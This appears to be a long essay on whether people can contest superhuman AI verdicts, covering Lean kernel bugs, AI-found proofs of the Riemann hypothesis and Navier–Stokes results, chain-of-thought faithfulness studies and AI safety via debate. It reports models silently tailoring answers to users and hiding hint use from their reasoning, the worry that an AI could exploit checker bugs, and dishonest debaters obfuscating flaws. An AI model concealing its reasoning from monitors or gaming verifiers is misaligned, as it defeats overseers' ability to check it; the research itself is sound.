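Lean's kernel is the small part of the program that has to accept every proof. If a step applies a theorem about even numbers to some number, the kernel checks for a proof that the number is even and rejects the step if there is none. Other parts of Lean, which help people and AI systems find the steps, can contain mistakes without doing harm because the kernel checks the result. A mathematician who relies on a Lean proof therefore has to trust the kernel, but doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

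*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean's developers have long advised people to run other checkers as well, in the hope that no two would share a bug. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI, because of a programming error. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the developers had a fix ready an hour after they learned of the bug. A week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker, had also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug that was no longer in the latest version.

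If each of two checkers would pass one false proof in 1,000, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one false proof in a million would get past both. That calculation understates the risk when an AI system can search for a proof that exploits weaknesses in both at once. Checkers may also share a design. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its handling of the relevant definitions was copied from the kernel. Agreement among five checkers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent ones would be, though it is still very strong.

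Some people worried that an AI system asked for a hard proof would look for a bug in the checker instead. Breitner has seen no system do this unless someone told it to, but he thought the remedy was a checker with a proof of its own soundness. He first tried to build one that justified each step in set theory as it ran, but it was too slow. His later checker, con-leche, relies on a general proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. Since a contradiction has no model, con-leche can't accept a proof of one unless set theory itself is inconsistent. It checked the whole Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on Sutherland's machine, while nanoda took nearly 28 minutes.

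*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its soundness under Breitner's heavy supervision. Lean's official kernel checked that soundness proof. A sceptic might call this circular, but a flawed Riemann proof would also have had to pass the official kernel and nanoda, neither of which Claude wrote, and anyone can recheck the soundness proof with another program. De Moura accepts that con-leche could still fail because of a fault in Lean's compiler or in the software that runs the finished program. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The same fault is unlikely to occur in both languages.

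### What a doubter can still challenge

Someone who doubts the result can still dispute the formal statement, the axioms or the checkers.

A proof gives some protection against a badly written statement, because no one can prove a false statement, barring a bug. A mistake like the zeros in Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem would therefore have come to light. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a library defined the zeta function so that it was never zero, the Riemann hypothesis would be trivially true and every checker would accept a proof of it. Mathlib's definition is unlikely to have such a flaw, because mathematicians have used it to prove known facts about the zeta function that would be false under a bogus definition.

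The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of symmetry, is less secure. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it, but the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't leave out a group, since the theorem would then be false, but it isn't good evidence against definitions so loose that anything satisfies them.

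Contributors to the online discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) had anticipated this difference. One of them, Timothy Chow, thought it much easier to set standards for famous conjectures than for an obscure lemma in a preprint, where an ordinary referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean version matches the English one. The Riemann hypothesis is so famous that it is about as easy a case as there could be.

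Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Alpöge's theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third governs how Lean groups equivalent objects. Rute warns that each additional axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. The list would also have revealed unfinished steps in some proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system. Those proofs turned out to be invalid in 2025, because a bug in an old version of Lean had let the steps through without a warning.

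Even the few mathematicians who reject the axiom of choice would have little reason to object to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that used it. The hypothesis can be restated as a claim about whole numbers, and a theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that any such claim provable in standard set theory is also provable without the axiom.

The checkers depend on the consistency of set theory and on working computers. Someone who suspects a faulty machine can run the check on her own. Sutherland gives instructions for running con-leche, which needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes a few minutes on a machine with 64 threads. Doubt about set theory is a deeper objection, but it would apply equally to most of modern mathematics.

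### Three other results of 2026

Other machine-found results from the same year were easier for people to examine. In July Alpöge announced that an AI model had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another, such as the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y). At each point, a number called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or flips space nearby. In this example the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map from (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes the first map. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has a polynomial map that undoes it.

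The counterexample has a determinant of −2 at every point but sends three different points to the same place, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. No map could undo it, because the shared output could have come from any of the three points. A person can check this by computing the determinant and substituting the three points, just as they can check Lander and Parkin's equation with a calculator. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, accepted that the counterexample was correct but still wanted "to be able to tell a story" about it. Even a short, fully readable result can therefore leave experts without an explanation.

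OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It allows zeros to the right of 1/2 but keeps them to the left of some fixed line short of 1, which still limits the fluctuations in the count of primes. OpenAI announced the result on 6 October, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists had unpacked the argument by the 19th. They had expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one combined known ideas in a way nobody had noticed, drawing partly on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered. Both were among the people trying to understand the proof, so it quickly reached experts who could recognise its parts and ask whether they fitted together.

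Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the proportion of the zeta function's zeros known to lie on Riemann's line from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. An employee who is not a mathematician had asked Claude to attempt the full hypothesis. Claude found this result instead, after 650 failed ideas and a second attempt in which about 60 copies of the model worked together. It combined earlier work by several mathematicians in a space of functions where zeros on the line count positively and zeros off it count negatively. A key step uses sums and sums of squares to set a minimum number of independent contributions. A simple inequality of this kind shows that if some numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five of them are not zero.

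In this case people examined the argument as well as the code. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician, Ralph Furman, studied the paper and wrote a shorter note for experts. Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, specialists from outside the company, also examined the paper, and a Lean version passed the standard comparison. The paper names Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification, while Furman and Alpöge take responsibility for communicating it. Anyone who doubts the proof can question people about the ideas and run a program to check the details.

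The paper and code for a result do not always agree. Bastounis and colleagues, whose work Torres summarises, found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one. Alpöge's proof could not have this problem because there was no written proof to compare it with.

### Whether an unreadable proof gives anyone a reason

Philosophers had argued about this kind of proof long before AI could find one. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used a computer to check more cases than anyone could realistically work through by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians therefore could not survey the proof, meaning look through it and follow it for themselves. In his view, they knew the theorem partly through a kind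 of experiment, the running of a computer, and would have to change their idea of proof if they accepted the theorem as proved.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability matters to how people check a proof but has no bearing on whether it is one. A calculation is still a calculation when it is too long for anyone to follow. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected the same year that mathematicians had always relied on calculation, and so on the assumption that the person or device doing it was reliable. If relying on that assumption makes a proof empirical, many traditional proofs were already empirical.

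Tymoczko's worry has lost some of its force since then. Appel and Haken's readers had to trust a program written only for the four-color theorem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the theorem in a general proof assistant, whose checker many people had tested on unrelated mathematics. Lean, the proof assistant used for the Riemann proof, has been tested in the same way. But a better checker still doesn't enable a person to follow the argument from beginning to end.

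*Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) traces the idea of surveyability to Ludwig Wittgenstein. He thought people must be able to reproduce a proof and recognise it as the same proof, though it need not be short or easy. Computers can now reproduce a file of any length and check that the result is the same. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same export, so in one sense they reproduced the proof, but none of them recognised the argument.

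In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be intelligible and shareable to justify a mathematical belief. They think mathematicians value proofs because they offer reasons that don't depend on anyone's word, since in principle a person can check the argument for themselves. They admit that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians often trust each other's results outside their own fields. The usual defence of ordinary proofs is that someone could turn them into complete formal ones. But De Toffoli and Duede think formal proofs have shown that mathematicians also want a proof to give them ideas they can grasp and pass on.

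Their argument is stronger as an account of what mathematicians want than as a reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who runs con-leche on the exported file relies on a program and a computer, much as an astronomer relies on a telescope, rather than on Alpöge's word or Claude's. She may also rely on the people who wrote the checker, but the reader of a specialised 300-page paper usually relies on far more people, because few readers check every result it cites. An intelligible argument can also be wrong. Torres gives the example of Alessandro Masullo's 940-page attempt at the same hypothesis, written without AI, which appeared online the day Alpöge released his code. Readers reported problems in it within hours.

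De Toffoli and Duede are right that something is missing, and Yehuda Rav described it in 1999. As Enayat explains, Rav thought that the value of a proof lies mostly in the methods, constructions and connections it contains. He imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could answer any mathematical question but would teach nobody a method. Unlike PYTHIAGORA's answers, the Riemann proof includes its methods in the code, and anyone may open a file and study a lemma. But a reader can learn little from a single lemma about why it is needed, and no one had yet worked through enough of them to explain the whole proof.

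Buzzard told Roytburg that he counts something as understood when a person can hold the idea in her head and work the result out again from it. If he were told that 131 × 137 is four million, for example, he would know without calculating that this was wrong, because the product of two odd numbers is odd. In late November 2026, mathematicians had excellent reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis, but by this test they did not understand why it was true.

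### Whether understanding will arrive later

Many mathematicians expect to understand such proofs eventually. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, trusted the proof because of the Lean certificate and thought it would take years to distil its ideas. The Lean and Mathlib communities looked forward to explaining them.

Tao (2026) argued in August, in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, that solving a problem has five stages. Someone generates a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then absorb it into their own work, and finally it enters the textbooks in its natural general form, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI speeds up the early stages far more than the late ones, so Tao expected unexplained proofs to pile up. He also warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well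 enough to explain, and this happened three months later.

Tao does not think that better AI-written explanations would be enough. In a proof written by people, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows where they struggled, and readers know to slow down there. A text that presents routine and difficult steps with equal polish is easier to read, but readers have a harder time learning from it. Absorbing a result also depends on other mathematicians choosing to use it, and neither its authors nor their tools can do that for them.

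In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, written on the day of Alpöge's release, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. A proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow came first, with a human-readable paper and a Lean version. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came second; its strategy was broadly clear, but its paper needed rewriting. The Riemann proof came last. From a very early look, Tao thought it used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large project connecting number theory with other areas of mathematics. He expected people to need some time to digest it, but noted that they could at least ask Alpöge for help.

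Within two weeks, on 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in an edition meant for reading. Rubinstein's team checked the shorter version, and all six kernels accepted it. Most of the original proof's 17 million lines were therefore unnecessary, and much of the length that made it unreadable came from how Alpöge and Claude had written it.

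Readers had also worked out the outline. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), an illustrated atlas of the argument, divides it into three parts. The first part shows that a certain weighted sum over the primes, minus its expected growth, stays below roughly √x on long stretches of the number line. The second part uses this bound to show that no zero has a real part greater than 1/2. A zero with real part 0.7, for example, would add a wave to the sum that rises as well as falls, and its height of about x^0.7 would eventually exceed the bound. The third part uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros with real part less than 1/2 (apart from −2, −4 and so on). A zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner with real part 0.7, which the second part has already ruled out.

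People can discuss the second and third parts, which use well-understood methods. The difficulty is all in proving the ceiling, which takes chains of about √x theta lifts, each turning one highly symmetric function into another, along with much else from modern number theory. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, still a draft, derives the hypothesis from a bound of this kind but reduces the bound to thirteen assumptions, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves the crucial arithmetic bound unproved. By early December, all three human-readable accounts still relied on the Lean code for the hardest step.

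The quasi-Riemann proof suggests that experts can sometimes close such a gap within weeks. But its ideas were already familiar, and several of the people who understood them best were working on it. The four-colour theorem is less encouraging. Mathematicians have cut the number of cases in the proof to 633, but after fifty years they still have no proof that a person could comfortably follow without a computer. A theorem may have no short explanation, and a certificate doesn't show whether one exists.

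### How the five conditions apply

The Lean proof meets most of the five conditions for a contestable reason better than any other kind of support for a superhuman verdict considered so far. It supports this particular theorem and does not depend on Claude's track record. A challenger can check it in an afternoon on a large rented computer. If the proof were wrong, a checker would almost certainly reject it. An objection could also change the verdict, because a single confirmed error in a necessary step would leave the theorem unproved until someone repaired the proof, regardless of what Anthropic thought.

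The condition about terms is harder to apply. A mathematician who knows Lean can read the statement and dispute it, and she can learn what the three axioms mean. A program can test the millions of other lines without her understanding them. But she can then contest only whether the theorem follows. She cannot yet argue that the theta lifts are a detour, or that a weaker ceiling would have been enough, because she would need to understand the whole argument.

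Mathematicians rely heavily on such arguments when deciding what to work on next. Alpöge expects his method to extend to the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. This expectation is also a verdict, but it has no certificate that others can check. To dispute it, another number theorist would need to know which steps depend on special features of the functions already covered, and the Lean proof did not provide that understanding.

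## Whether the stated reasons are the ones that support the verdict

Few people will read a formal proof that is hundreds of thousands of lines long. If a written paper comes with it, mathematicians read the paper instead. They look for gaps, borrow its lemmas, and may assume that the checking program has verified the argument they are reading. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the program may have checked a different argument. If it did, someone who finds a mistake in the paper has refuted reasons that the verdict did not depend on.

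### A checked theorem and an unchecked paper

Their simplest example concerns the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this fact and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and treats both factors as non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a Lean proof that compiles. A square is never negative, and neither is x + 1 when x is at least −1. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but the written proof is still wrong.

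This happens because AI systems usually produce such translations by drafting a formal proof with the written one as a guide, then revising the draft until the checker accepts it. No step compares the two arguments. If the written proof contains a real error, a faithful translation can't pass, so the system can succeed only by departing from the written proof. It can also depart from a correct proof. In a second example, about tables of numbers called symmetric matrices, the model left out the main step of a valid proof and used a more direct argument.

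DeDeo and Duede (2026) argue in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* that a formal translation supports a written proof only if it represents the theorem adequately and also tracks the steps of the argument. They illustrate the second requirement with a common faulty version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime, multiply all the whole numbers up to N, and add 1. No number from 2 to N divides the result, so the faulty proof concludes that the result is prime. But if N is 5, the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. It follows only that the result has a prime factor larger than N. Lean users can easily prove Euclid's theorem, but doing so doesn't repair the faulty version.

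OpenAI's most famous result of 2026, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations announced on 8 September, has a mismatch of this kind. The equations describe how fluids such as water flow. According to the proof, a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, its speed growing without limit. Gamburd (2026) writes in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that the paper is 166 pages long and the Lean code 616,000 lines, and that soon after the announcement he knew of nobody who had read the whole paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians accept the proof as correct but struggle to learn from it. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, says that the paper "is not written for humans".

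The clearest discrepancy that Bastounis and colleagues found concerns a lemma about reversing a certain kind of differentiation. To control the first m derivatives of the output, the paper's version requires control of m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5.

Both arguments split the input into waves of different frequencies and add up what each wave contributes. Each extra controlled derivative shrinks the contribution of a wave of frequency k by a factor of about k, and reversing the differentiation can cancel one such factor. Four extra derivatives therefore leave contributions of about 1/k³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so the total behaves like the sum of k × 1/k³ = 1/k², which is finite. With only three extra derivatives, it would behave like the sum of 1/k, which grows without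 limit. The Lean proof uses contributions of about 1/k⁴, so it needs five extra derivatives, while the paper's argument needs only four.

The paper's argument seems sound at this point, and a specialist could check it in a few minutes, but Lean did not check it. A mathematician who wanted to reuse the lemma for a function with only four extra derivatives under control would have to rely on the paper alone.

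The second discrepancy is larger. To show that two solutions of the equations must be identical, the paper bounds the effect of pressure in a large region by citing a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. Instead of that theorem, the Lean proof uses an easier special case and a different inequality, and its bound contains an additional quantity. If someone found that the paper had misapplied the published theorem, the paper's proof would have a gap, but the verdict would be unaffected. To undermine the verdict, they would need to find a fault in the formal statement, the axioms or the checkers, as with the Riemann proof.

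Bastounis and colleagues say they are not claiming that the written proof is wrong. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but argue that the paper needs the same scrutiny from referees as any other. OpenAI does not seem to have replied in public. It had described the code as formalising "the results presented in" the paper, which need not mean that every step matches, but readers could easily take the code as support for the whole text. They may have to get used to judging the code and the text separately. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post written the day after the announcement, observes that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way that explains it.

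### Whether anyone can check the match

Translating the Lean proof back into English would not solve the problem, because someone would then have to check that translation. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful formal version. For example, a textbook might define a number as the smallest n for which some equation has no whole-number solutions, and then state an obvious fact about that number. If no such n exists, the text describes nothing. But a translator can write a definition that gives 0 when no such n exists, and Lean will accept the obvious fact. Deciding in general whether such an n exists is harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of predicting whether a program will ever stop.

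That theorem covers every possible text, and it doesn't prevent anyone from comparing one paper with one formal proof. Bastounis and colleagues did this. When they pointed GPT-6 Astra to the two passages, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes, although confirming the mismatches by hand was slow.

Large projects are more worrying. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Meta counted 56 per cent of the target statements in one book as formalised, but a member of the Lean community who went through them could not find one without a fatal error.

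People who formalise proofs by hand give a sceptic more to check. DeDeo and Duede explain that the work is so laborious that formalisers have to follow a plan based on the original argument and break the proof into many small statements. One paper with 17 labelled results became at least 910 separate declarations in Lean. A mathematician can compare these with the paper one at a time without following the code that proves them, which is roughly how the fifth derivative was found.

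### Language models that state their reasoning

Most verdicts come with no formal proof. Instead, a language model writes out its reasoning in ordinary English, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This text often reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers have tested whether it is one.

The usual test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B, and checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version. The researchers choose questions that a model answers correctly without help, then add a hint that points to a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance. If the hint changes 80 answers and the reasoning acknowledges its influence in 20 of them, the model scores 25 per cent for faithfulness.

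In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a well-known test of this kind and found that models trained to reason frequently followed a hint without mentioning it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a rough figure of less than 20 per cent for how often the models admitted using the hint.

Newer models still leave things out of their stated reasoning, and how much depends on where the hint comes from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models with public weights. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model also saw evidence of the user's politics, either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.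 The team counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is a stricter test than counting any mention of the preference.

Every model's reasoning was less likely to acknowledge tailoring when the evidence came through a tool or when the model had to infer the preference. Acknowledgement rates were lower for the tool than for the user's message by between 8 and 77 percentage points, depending on the model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. The rate of silent tailoring is the share of all answers that follow the preference without acknowledging it in the reasoning. If half the answers follow the preference and 40 per cent of those acknowledge it, the silent share is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent.

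These figures probably overstate the concealment. Between 43 and 58 per cent of answers matched the user's preference, but with only two sides to choose from, some may have matched by coincidence, in which case there was no influence to admit. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out questions on which the model took a firm position without any evidence about the user, but they could not remove it. Coincidence could also explain part of the gap if models made less use of information that came through a tool. The rates also depend on the judge. A second AI judge found more admissions for every model than the first, though it confirmed the main pattern.

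More encouragingly, Emmons and colleagues found that stated reasoning stays informative when the model needs it to get the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) confirms this by comparing two kinds of hint in eleven models. A simple hint gives the letter of the answer. A complex hint gives a calculation whose result stands for the letter, with 0 for A, 1 for B and so on. A model can follow the simple hint without mentioning it, but to use the complex one it generally has to work through the calculation in its reasoning, where a reader can see it.

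Even then, a reader may not be able to tell which part of the reasoning the answer depended on. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by stopping a model after each step and having it continue 50 times. A step counted as important if it raised the share of continuations that ended in the original answer. In one geometry problem, a model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect, but the second, in which the model found a wrong sign in the position of one point, raised the share from about 52 to 94 per cent. The two remarks looked equally important on the page, and AI judges asked to pick out the steps that mattered were much less accurate than the measurements would have allowed.

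Du and colleagues also found that a model was often likely to be right before it had written anything. One small model had a better than even chance of reaching the correct answer from the first step in 24 per cent of its responses with its reasoning mode off, and in 61 per cent with it on. The text that follows such a start may be good mathematics, but it made little difference to the outcome. On the hardest problems, however, almost every response contained at least one step that affected the outcome. The team tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact proportions may not hold for the strongest systems.

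### Reasons that stand on their own and reasons that rest on judgement

Whether unfaithful reasoning matters depends on the kind of reason the reader has been given. A person can test some reasons without relying on whoever offers them, such as the mating line that begins with the knight's move to h6, or Lander and Parkin's equation. The line would still end in checkmate if the engine had found it by luck or copied it from a book. Similarly, if a mathematician guesses a theorem from a picture and publishes an algebraic proof without mentioning the picture, her readers still have everything they need to contest the result.

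Other reasons rest on the judgement of whoever gives them. Suppose a commentary on the quiet Spanish position says that Black's two bishops are worth something, but that White's extra pawn on the king's side outweighs them. A player can see the bishops and the pawn, but she can't check the comparison. Her only ground for accepting it is that a far better judge made it. If the engine's evaluation came from something else, such as the safety of Black's king, the engine never made that comparison, so its track record supports the evaluation of +0.2 but not the commentary.

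Objecting to an unfaithful commentary is also a waste of effort. Suppose the player shows that Black's pawns will soon free the bishops, which are therefore stronger than the commentary said. If the commentary was faithful, her objection is a reason to revise the engine's evaluation, or at least to explain what still favours White. If it was unfaithful, the evaluation can stay at +0.2 even though she is right, because the point she refuted never supported it.

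American appeal courts can review a trial judge's stated reasons without asking about her motives, as Babic and colleagues describe. This works because appeal judges are roughly as good at weighing evidence as trial judges, so they can test the stated reasons by weighing the considerations themselves. Nobody can do this for a judge who weighs considerations better than anyone else. People have to take that judge's weighing on trust, so they need to know that the stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they describe the weighing that took place.

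A faithful reason can still be a bad one, but the person affected can test it. A loan applicant whose SHAP figures describe the model exactly can look for past cases in which the weight given to two defaults led to bad decisions. If she finds any, they also count against her own refusal, because the same weight produced it.

Faithfulness can be tested, at least in games. If a commentary attributes White's advantage to the pawns, an analyst can move one pawn to remove the supposed pawn advantage, change nothing else, and run the engine again. If the evaluation hardly changes, that is evidence against the commentary. The test is imperfect, since moving a pawn may also open a line for a rook, but a series of such changes would expose many false accounts.

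There is reason to expect false accounts of this kind. The experiments with complex hints suggest that stated reasoning is most reliable when the model cannot get the answer without writing the steps down. Weighing one feature of a position against another may not require written steps. A chess network does it in a single pass through its layers, and a language model may do something similar before it writes its first word. If so, a written account is least likely to be faithful when the reader has to rely entirely on it being faithful. Nobody has shown this directly, since the hint experiments used multiple-choice questions, not superhuman evaluations.

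The Navier–Stokes paper is in a better position because specialists can test its claims and arguments without knowing how OpenAI's system found them. Its mismatch with the Lean code misleads only readers who accept the paper because the code compiled. Those readers need the two texts to match, but neither text has to describe how the system worked.

### Reasons that persuade without helping people judge

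Reasons can also change how people respond to a verdict without making them better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from an AI system, with and without explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

An effect like this can look like a benefit. Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. Without explanations, people accept 80 per cent of its answers, whether right or wrong, and choose the opposite for the rest. They accept 760 right answers and overturn 10 wrong ones, which makes 770 correct decisions. If explanations raise acceptance to 90 per cent for both right and wrong answers, the total rises to 860, but people overturn only 5 of the 50 errors. Anyone who measured only the accuracy of people's decisions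 would conclude that the explanations had helped, although they had halved the number of errors people caught. The more accurate the system, the more its users gain by agreeing with it, and the less their accuracy shows about whether they can contest its answers.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps people make better decisions with an AI system's advice only if it lets them verify the advice. If a system answers that 30,031 is not a prime number, the explanation "it equals 59 × 509" lets anyone with a calculator confirm the answer, and no one could give an equally good explanation for the opposite answer. The explanation "it resembles other numbers that are not prime" could accompany a right or wrong answer. Their argument matches the fourth condition for a contestable reason, that the check would probably fail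 if the verdict were wrong. It also explains why fluent reasoning can do harm, since a reader who cannot verify the steps may treat their number and polish as evidence, and a model can produce many polished steps for a bad answer.

Those studies concerned people and older systems. Some newer experiments test whether another AI system judges better when it can read a model's reasoning. Gema and colleagues had two AI monitors look for answers that models had tailored to a user's preference, with and without the chain of thought. Reading the reasoning helped the weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, whether the preference came from the user's message or through a tool. It detectably helped the stronger one, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the preference came from the user's message. The models were less likely to say what they were doing when the preference came through a tool.

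## Contesting a verdict with the help of another AI

When an AI monitor finds fault with another model's answer, it gives a person a second verdict that she may be no better able to check than the first. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of her instead. Each attacks the weakest step in the other's case, the dispute narrows with every exchange, and she judges only the small question left at the end. If this works, she could find out whether an objection to a superhuman verdict succeeds, even if she could never check the verdict alone.

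### How a debate narrows a dispute

Both systems see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which one gave her more true, useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Each system chooses its own answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

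Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting prime numbers. Suppose one system, the claimant, gives seven as the number of primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The claimant must split its total between the two halves of the range, and the other system, the critic, picks the half where the figure is wrong. They repeat this until a single number is left.

| Range in dispute | Claimant's count | True count |
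|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge checks that the claimant's figures add up at each split, then checks whether 15 is prime. Because 15 equals 3 × 5, the claimant loses. A dispute about the primes up to a trillion would take only about 40 splits.

Debate saves so much work because it follows a single branch of the argument. A full proof that White wins a chess position might have to cover 30¹⁰ lines, but a debate covers only the line that the two sides think most critical.

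Irving and colleagues also imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The critic says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The claimant replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and the two continue until they disagree about one simple inference. Because the critic named the *first* mistake, it cannot retreat to an earlier one when it loses the point. Even if the judge doesn't know what a "left adjoint" is, she can see that A is unique if both sides agree that A is the left adjoint of B, that B is unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Judging this way would relax the condition that reasons must use terms the challenger can learn, since the challenger would need to follow only their logic. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether real people can spot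 a hidden flaw in statements full of words they don't understand.

### What a limited judge could settle in theory

The paper supports the proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies questions by the time or memory needed to answer them. The theorem replaces the human judge with a simple program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single system gives H evidence for its answer, H can settle the questions in a class called NP, where every true "yes" has a proof that H can check. One such question is whether a large number has a factor in a certain range, since the factor itself is the proof.

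In a debate about a question q, the answer is yes if

there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes.

The claimant chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, and the critic chooses the statements in between. If the length of the debate can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the same H can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. PSPACE includes the question of who wins a game such as Go with perfect play, provided that the rules limit the number of moves.

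The theorem assumes optimal play, so neither side misses its best statement. In the dispute about primes up to a trillion, the critic must know at each of the 40 splits which half contains the error. If only one half is wrong each time, a critic that guessed would reach the false figure about once in a trillion attempts. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real systems to settle everything in PSPACE.

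They suggest that even a novice could judge a move by AlphaZero by having two copies of the program play out the rest of the game and then counting the score. If both copies played perfectly, the result would show whether the position after the move was won. But when players make small mistakes, one game hardly distinguishes the best move from a slightly worse one, as with AlphaGo's shoulder hit.

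Debate is also poorly suited to judgements that weigh many considerations at once. It follows one line of argument, but the verdict on the quiet Spanish position depends on how much Black's bishops are worth compared with White's pawns. Irving and colleagues propose that one side summarise all the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary. They think this works if the parts combine simply, for example by addition, but are unsure about other cases. Wu suspects that there is no short argument behind KataGo's preference for the shoulder hit. If so, a second copy of KataGo can't produce one by arguing against the first.

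### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano reported a more basic problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after trying debate with human debaters and judges. After fixing several faults in the rules, they found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose fatal error is very hard to find. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution to it.

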